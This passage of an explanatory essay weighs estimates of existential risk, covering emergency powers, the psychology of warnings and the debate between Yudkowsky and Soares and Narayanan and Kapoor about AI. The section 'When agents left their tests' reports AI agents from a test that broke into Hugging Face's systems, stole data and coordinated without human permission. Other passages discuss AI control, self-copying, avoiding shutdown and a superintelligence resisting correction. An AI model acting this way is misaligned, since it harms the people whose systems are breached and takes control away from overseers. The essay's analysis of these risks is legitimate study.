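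Both charges have good replies. A person can care a great deal about extinction without accepting any of the three beliefs. Suppose someone wants 8 billion ordinary people to keep living on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives future generations only 1% of the weight of people alive now. At 1%, those thousand centuries are worth as much as ten at full weight. If later risks are low enough for that future to be likely, extinction would still be far worse by this person's values than the loss of the present century alone.

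The record of bans is mixed. The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against it, and a country may find it easier to give up weather modification than a weapon that would win a war. Not everyone who worries about existential risk assumes that nobody can stop a technology. For example, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked others to stop working towards them.

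Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. They want groups of ordinary citizens to discuss which risks are acceptable, and they cite research suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a less diverse group of more capable people. Such discussions are a reasonable way to settle disagreements about values, since the whole population bears the risk, but they are less promising for estimating probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public were much less accurate than experts and superforecasters on the short-term questions, and their estimates of extinction changed enormously with the wording of the question.

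Money and friendship may also affect which arguments people publish. In the post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer describes losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. People had disagreed about whether it should be published, and whether funders linked to effective altruism would stop supporting its authors and their institutions. This is one side's account, and Cremer and Kemp also thank almost two dozen reviewers. But if researchers fear losing funding for questioning high estimates, the published literature will contain too few criticisms of those estimates.

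### Emergency politics

A claim about existential risk can also distort politics by giving governments a reason to take powers that people would normally refuse them. In *Existential security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed treating threats to humanity as a matter of security. He thought the usual national security approach could make such threats worse, so he wanted a new one that would protect humankind as a whole.

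In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) examine what such a policy might permit. They start from securitisation theory, which studies what happens when officials describe a problem as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the public accepts the description, officials can justify measures outside normal politics.

Hobson and Corry's first worry is about who speaks for humanity. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have often excluded others from it, so a powerful state might present its own interests as everyone's.

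They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat, such as an approaching army, is direct and visible, and people can usually tell when it is over. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, so an emergency that officials declare because of a risk might never end. Bostrom's plan for worldwide surveillance, for example, is meant to stop people from using inventions that don't exist yet, so nobody could ever say it was complete.

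Hobson and Corry doubt that governments can simply extend security policy from one country to the whole planet. They fear this would lead to rule by a "global security elite" within the existing hierarchy of states.

Cremer and Kemp give some historical evidence for these worries. They call the tendency of governments to meet a crisis by taking emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The danger of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to give its president sole power to order a launch. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since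 already less competent governments might have relied on them more.

All this is a reason for caution about remedies, but it doesn't affect the size of the risk. A danger can be real even if a government uses it as an excuse. Many useful precautions, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, don't require emergency powers. People who fear authoritarian government may deny a risk because they dislike the remedies proposed for it. They would do better to estimate the risk first, then include the danger of each remedy when comparing policies.

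### What warnings do to their audience

Researchers can test Pinker's claim that talk of doom makes people fatalistic, because it is about psychology. For the same reason, they can test the common complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that are already happening.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint about distraction in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

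Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained concerned about immediate harms. If the three experiments were the same size and split participants evenly among the three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people. With groups that size, the experiments would usually detect a shift of a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, so they would very likely have detected it if the headlines had greatly distracted people from immediate harms.

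In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. Reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years. The experiments also measured concern, and people can become more concerned about two problems at once. Government budgets and newspaper front pages are limited, so one subject could still displace another there.

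Some people dismiss warnings about AI because they think the warnings do harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how people discuss risk in public, examines an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editorial called such talk "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Whether talk is constructive depends on its effects, and Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of the effect the editorial warned about. Even if they had found it, that would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

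The framing of extinction also affects how bad people think it would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American public and a group of British students. Much like Parfit, the researchers compared extinction with a catastrophe that kills most of humanity but lets the survivors recover. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with the recoverable catastrophe.

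More of them did so when the question was about an animal species instead of humans, when extinction involved less direct harm to people, or when they were prompted to think about long-term consequences. People seem to think first of the deaths, and 8 billion deaths are not very different in kind from 7 billion. Stressing the loss of future generations can therefore make a risk seem more important without changing its probability. That isn't necessarily a distortion, because it may draw attention to something people had overlooked.

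There is less evidence about fatalism. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction from AI have not led to lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. They think concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people.

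Trippenbach and colleagues mostly work for campaign and communications groups, so they are mainly interested in which messages persuade people. Pinker fears that people will believe the warnings and give up, while Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the warnings seem too remote to act on. A direct test of Pinker's claim would give some people a high estimate of the risk and others a low one, then measure what they did about it over the following months.

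### The same tests for optimism

An optimist who rejects a high estimate as distorted should apply the same tests to the low one. The most familiar problem is survivorship, because only people who have escaped catastrophe can look back on a good record. The anthropic shadow is an extreme form of this, but the problem also arises where those who lose are still around to report it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. It loses an average of $10.20 each time, yet an investor has an 82% chance of starting with ten gains in a row and so having a perfect record up to that point.

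Trusting past trends carries a similar danger. The founders of Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund, included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. Their model, based on historical data, gave a negligible probability to the market conditions of 1998. The fund lost more than $500 million in a single day that year. Dams and levees can also mislead people. They prevent small floods, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain. The rare large flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. Technology that has prevented many small disasters could likewise make people overconfident about large ones.

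Trends are still useful, and extending them worked well on the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament. But a long trend provides little information about an event that would end it, so the fall in child mortality is almost no evidence about the chance that someone will deliberately release a virus.

Arguments that defensive technology will arrive in time also have to allow for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their projects to go smoothly. In one study, psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case prediction. If vaccine developers are similarly overconfident, the dangerous period between a new weapon and its defence will last longer than they plan. People building dangerous technology are also prone to the fallacy, so it can make a danger seem closer than it is. Yudkowsky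 once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he thought the claim was "complete gibberish", because he could not say where such precise numbers had come from.

Calm experts can be wrong too. Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's proposal to use a chain reaction in nuclear weapons because he considered the possibility too remote to investigate. Lord Kelvin concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth could not have existed for as long as 40 million years.

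Commercial interest is another reason to examine reassurance closely. A company that sells a technology may lose money if customers or governments come to fear it, and its employees may find it easier to believe the product is safe. Alarm can also bring in money, since authors sell books about the end of the world and research centres attract donations to study it. According to Cremer and Kemp, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million by December 2021 for work on potential risks from advanced AI, though some of this work concerned non-existential risks.

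In the dispute over influenza experiments, Fouchier's own work was at stake, while Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a moratorium. These motives are a good reason to check each side's assumptions about laboratory accidents, but judging which assumptions are better requires the accident records.

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about how much evidence a warning needs. Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's view that apocalyptic predictions need stronger evidence than other claims because the stakes are higher. The title *Big bang, low bar* suggests the opposite principle, that people should take a possible disaster seriously at a lower probability if it would be very large. The two are compatible if people use Sagan's principle to decide what to believe and the other to decide what to investigate. A 1% chance of a dangerous flaw in a nuclear reactor justifies inspecting the reactor, but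 not announcing that it will explode.

### A checklist run on "one in six"

Ord's figure is a good test for these questions because he defines it clearly and many people repeat it.

- What outcome does the figure cover? Anyone who quotes one in six as the chance of extinction has changed the claim, because Ord also counts an irrevocable collapse of civilisation.
- Whose values decide what counts? A person who would accept a permanent return to life without farming should leave out that outcome and give a lower number. Ord has not published separate figures for each kind of outcome, so nobody can say how much lower.
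- How exact is it? Ord claims only the right order of magnitude. If that means within a factor of about three in either direction, his figure is consistent with any risk from about 5% to about 50%.
- What evidence supports the largest parts? Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are both judgements. The one for AI matters most, because replacing his 10% with 1% would lower the total to about 8%.
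- What does it assume people will do? Ord allows for the precautions he expects, and without them he would say one in three. A reader who thinks governments are likely to ban the most dangerous technologies should give a lower figure than his, and one who expects them to do nothing should give a higher one.
- Would the number survive a change of wording? A reader can write down their own estimate as a percentage, and on another day as odds of one in something. If the two differ tenfold, they don't have a settled estimate to set against Ord's.
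- What is the claim being used to justify? One in six may be a good reason to pay for disease monitoring even if the true risk is much lower. It is not a good enough reason for permanent emergency powers, which carry an existential risk of their own.
- Would a low figure pass the same tests? Someone who says one in 600 also has to define the outcome, give evidence about AI and pandemics, and explain what they expect people to do. Humanity's survival since 1945 is only weak evidence for the low figure, because the chance of surviving those 81 years would have been about 86% at a risk of one in six per century and 99.9% at one in 600.

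## Applying the steps to advanced AI

Ord and Fodor disagree widely about the risk from advanced AI. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think extinction is almost certain if people build machines far more intelligent than humans.

### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that literal human extinction will follow if any group builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, with anything like present methods and understanding. In that case, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare).

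This claim is conditional, so it isn't an estimate of the risk for this century. Someone who accepts it completely but sees only a 30% chance that anyone will build such a machine by 2100 should put the risk from this cause at 30%. Carlsmith's estimate is much lower partly because he gave middling probabilities to steps that Yudkowsky and Soares consider nearly certain.

On the book's website, in *Are you just pessimistic?*, they reduce the argument to four steps:

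- Researchers are trying to build AI systems far smarter than any human.
- At some point they will probably succeed.
- Present methods give people very little ability to choose what future those systems steer towards.
- The systems could steer in many directions, and most of these are bad for humans.

The phrase "at some point" sets no date, so the argument is harder to refute. A run of safe years is little evidence against it.

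The argument depends mostly on the claim that people have little control over a system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody writes goals into those numbers or can reliably read goals from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why most directions are bad by imagining someone who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens, but the stories would not make it likely. The outcome is so specific that it will happen only if whoever shapes the world is trying to bring it about. Yudkowsky and Soares think a future that is good for humans is just as specific.

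The comparison with whales is less convincing if someone is trying to bring about the good outcome, as AI developers are. They keep training a system until it behaves as they want. The comparison can't settle whether this training shapes the goals of a superintelligence or only the behaviour of systems still weak enough to correct.

People usually learn to control a technology by making mistakes. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider it impossible to make a superintelligence pursue human goals. They fear that people will get only one try, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct it.

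Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes another step in the argument, the claim that a superintelligent system would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Its author thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares overestimate how much the technology will transform the world and underestimate how easily humans could stay in control. The objection is substantial because a machine that outthinks everyone would still need some way to act in the physical world. The objection would fail if the machine could get enough people to act for it by persuading, paying or deceiving them.

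General pessimism is a poor explanation of Yudkowsky and Soares's view of AI, though that doesn't make any of the four steps more likely to be true. They describe themselves as keener than most people on nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, people who feared AI tended to fear other threats too. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that humanity can still "hit the brakes", and that with a lot more time it could build superintelligence safely.

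### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because a new method has large effects only after companies turn it into products and organisations change how they work.

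One of their examples is the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know in advance. Failures like this make people slow to trust complex systems where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity spread slowly for a different reason. Its productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

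Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI, but it doesn't prevent every kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on control for safety. This means limiting and monitoring what a system can do, so that people are safe even if its goals are wrong. In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

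Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Ord could agree that AI will probably turn out to be normal, since he gives a 90% chance that it won't cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. To reject his 10% estimate for such a catastrophe, they also have to show that the worst outcomes are very unlikely. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories can't show that, so their case against extinction depends on whether control works.

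Kapoor and Narayanan have clarified their position since 2025 more than they have changed it. The guide says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that AI's social effects are unpredictable. It also warns readers not to become more sympathetic to the thesis when a new model disappoints them, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough, because the thesis concerns the slow path from capability to impact. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted in *AI as Normal Technology* that evidence was mounting that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can work on some tasks for very long periods.

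A thesis that is consistent with both disappointments and breakthroughs needs some other test. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, disputes both predictions. If either proved wrong, AI would have exceeded human ability in an area where Narayanan and Kapoor expected it not to, but connecting this to extinction would still take a separate argument.

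*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) explains that its safety argument never depended on slow adoption. Attackers can use a new tool without waiting for any organisation to reform itself, so safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. The paper recommends resilience, which means building many defences throughout society, and defensive accelerationists recommend much the same. It opposes government restrictions that come before any harm has occurred, fall on people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking, unless the justification is unusually strong.

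### Are the probabilities too unreliable?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using estimates of the probability of extinction from AI in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or having a good forecasting record. They think none of these is available for extinction from AI, because nothing like it has happened before, nobody has a theory of it comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts, and someone who predicts elections well may have no skill at predicting it.

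Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, under a common scoring rule, which forecaster was better.

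A test made up only of very unlikely events would reveal the error much sooner. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events should expect about five to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, a result that would have had less than a 1% chance if the forecasts had been right. But the test would not show who can forecast extinction from AI, because it would cover other rare events.

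*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, whose author works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can track who has been right about AI progress. That is a good reason to collect forecasts of progress, but a weaker reason to collect forecasts of extinction, because forecasters' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to their long-term estimates of risk.

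Low estimates of the risk are as unreliable as high ones. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions on AI would increase it. He suggested policies that make sense across a range of estimates, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want from resilience.

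### The concerned and the sceptical

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out what evidence would change their minds about AI. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other 11 were concerned about AI, and all were experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

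They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below 1 million, or world output stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Ord's because it excludes a permanent dictatorship over billions of people.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Arguments explain only part of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

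The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned participants would be reassured if it did not. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

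The institute gives an example of why even an informative question may change so little. A sceptic starts with a 1% estimate and thinks a worrying event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The sceptic learns a lot either way, but the estimate stays far below 20%.

The two groups also differed in the evidence they wanted, with the concerned caring most about progress in aligning AI with human goals and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability mattered little to either group. Both already thought it likely that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics.

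The sceptics and the concerned differed more in their general picture of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned started from the fact that large mammals on most continents often died out after humans arrived. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

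The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Their forecasts were closer partly because this question covered a wider range of outcomes and partly because it covered a longer period.

One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies in the same way as to a 25% chance. The cost-effectiveness calculation for people alive now partly supports this view. If every such catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the sceptics' 0.12% would mean 9.6 million expected deaths. Removing a tenth of that risk would be as cost-effective as bed nets if it cost up to $4.8 billion. With the concerned group's 20%, the limit would be $800 billion. Both groups could therefore support a research programme that costs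 a few billion dollars and cuts the risk by a tenth, but perhaps only the concerned group would support measures that cost hundreds of billions.

### The forecasts of mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports AI experts' forecasts of both moderate and extreme harm, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

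These figures are weak evidence for choosing between the views of Yudkowsky and Soares and those of Narayanan and Kapoor. An event with 50 deaths is on the scale of an air crash, and powerful normal technologies cause such accidents too. The panel's forecasts of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity are more relevant. They cover a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

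| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters judged that rapid progress would make the risk five times as high by 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high by 2030. They explained that it would leave governments and societies less time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think people needn't worry so much about the speed of development, because they can manage the risks when they put AI to use. The table doesn't refute this view, because the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes, and the numbers are judgements.

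The median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. People who disagree about where AI ranks among the threats may therefore be disagreeing about how capable it will be by 2030.

### Where the arguments divide

In *Why They Disagree* (first posted December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the points on which optimists and pessimists disagree. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. They then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find which premises conflicted.

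About 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values. In debates about AI and human relationships, by contrast, about a third of the disagreements concerned values.

One pair with opposing views is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people's own AI assistants will protect them from hostile systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require keeping the most complex software ever written free of errors indefinitely. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people could recover from a failure.

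Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can foresee and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process beyond human foresight. The whale argument also depends on whether AI's makers can control it, because a specific outcome is unlikely only if nobody can steer towards it.

Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 compared with 5.47. This gives critics more to reject, and may matter most to people like the sceptics in the 2023 study, who distrusted long theoretical arguments. The paper maps what podcast guests argue, which may differ from what convinced them. But the 2023 study, which used a different method and different people, also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes.

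### When agents left their tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company said AI agents had carried out the whole attack through tens of thousands of automated actions. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited weaknesses in the software that processed it. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that they stole data over several days and that Hugging Face alerted the FBI.

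The agents came from a test at OpenAI. The security company CultureAI describes similar reports from Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August that they had paused some of their training or testing, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in September.

The worried reading focuses on what the agents chose to do. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner about a message board that agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems. Klein observed that the agents never asked any human for permission to coordinate this way. This would be expected if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, developers have little control over what their systems aim at.

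Bitdefender, another security company, published a more ordinary interpretation. It argued that the agents did not break free of robust safety measures, because OpenAI had failed to isolate its test properly, and that OpenAI should be held responsible. Hugging Face's own AI-based defences also detected the attack. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, one would expect failures that testing missed, followed by better rules. They cite the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, after which regulators introduced automatic halts to trading.

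Neither view fits every detail of the incident. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, but these agents did their damage during a test. It is also surprising that a leading developer failed to control its agents if control is not particularly hard, although developers can leave out safeguards that are easy to build. Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why people were able to notice the failure, stop it and learn from it. They can reply that people will no longer be able to do so once the agents are much more capable.

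How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose someone gives the worried view a 20% chance of being right, and thinks such an incident had a 90% chance of happening by now if that view is right and a 45% chance if it is wrong. The incident should then raise their estimate from 20% to 33%. If they think careless testing made the incident equally likely either way, they should stay at 20%. Anyone choosing these numbers now already knows the incident happened, so forecasts written before July would be better evidence.

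Sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, and this incident is closer to such a demonstration than any theoretical argument is. But their strongest shared question was about AI copying itself to survive or avoiding shutdown, which is different from breaking into a company's systems. The pauses are weak evidence for both sides. They show that developers can stop some work after a failure, which people who trust ordinary institutions would expect and which Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to start again.

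### Facts, burden of proof and inevitability

Many of these disagreements are about present or future facts. Researchers can study whether training shapes a system's goals, whether agents stay within the limits people set, and whether defenders can keep up with attackers. The hardest factual question is whether control would still work on a system much more capable than its makers, because experiments on weaker systems can't fully answer it.

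Other disagreements are about the burden of proof. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a fifty-fifty chance of extinction would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Further research on AI can't settle which of these standards is right.

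As with other risks, the amount of evidence needed depends on what the claim is used to justify. Isolating test systems properly is justified even if AI could never cause extinction, since it prevents ordinary break-ins. A worldwide ban on advanced AI needs a much stronger case, because it might require intrusive enforcement and would forgo large benefits if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can stop or redirect the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers are likely to create superintelligent machines, and they want governments to stop the research. Reason's review wrongly says they consider this outcome inevitable. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines its own future, but they are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that a halt could work. They argue that attempts to keep dangerous AI from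 spreading would constantly erode, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace stronger claims of inevitability through more than a century of writing. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge declared that a technological transformation of humanity was certain, although nobody could yet predict how. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has called this transformation humanity's "destiny". Bostrom makes the more modest claim that superintelligence is likely if present trends continue and the technology proves feasible.

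Optimists and pessimists can both assume that a transformation is coming and disagree only about whether it will be good. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Fisher and Severini warn that belief in such a transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. A government that is sure its rival will build a superintelligence has a reason to build one sooner, and its rival can reason the same way.
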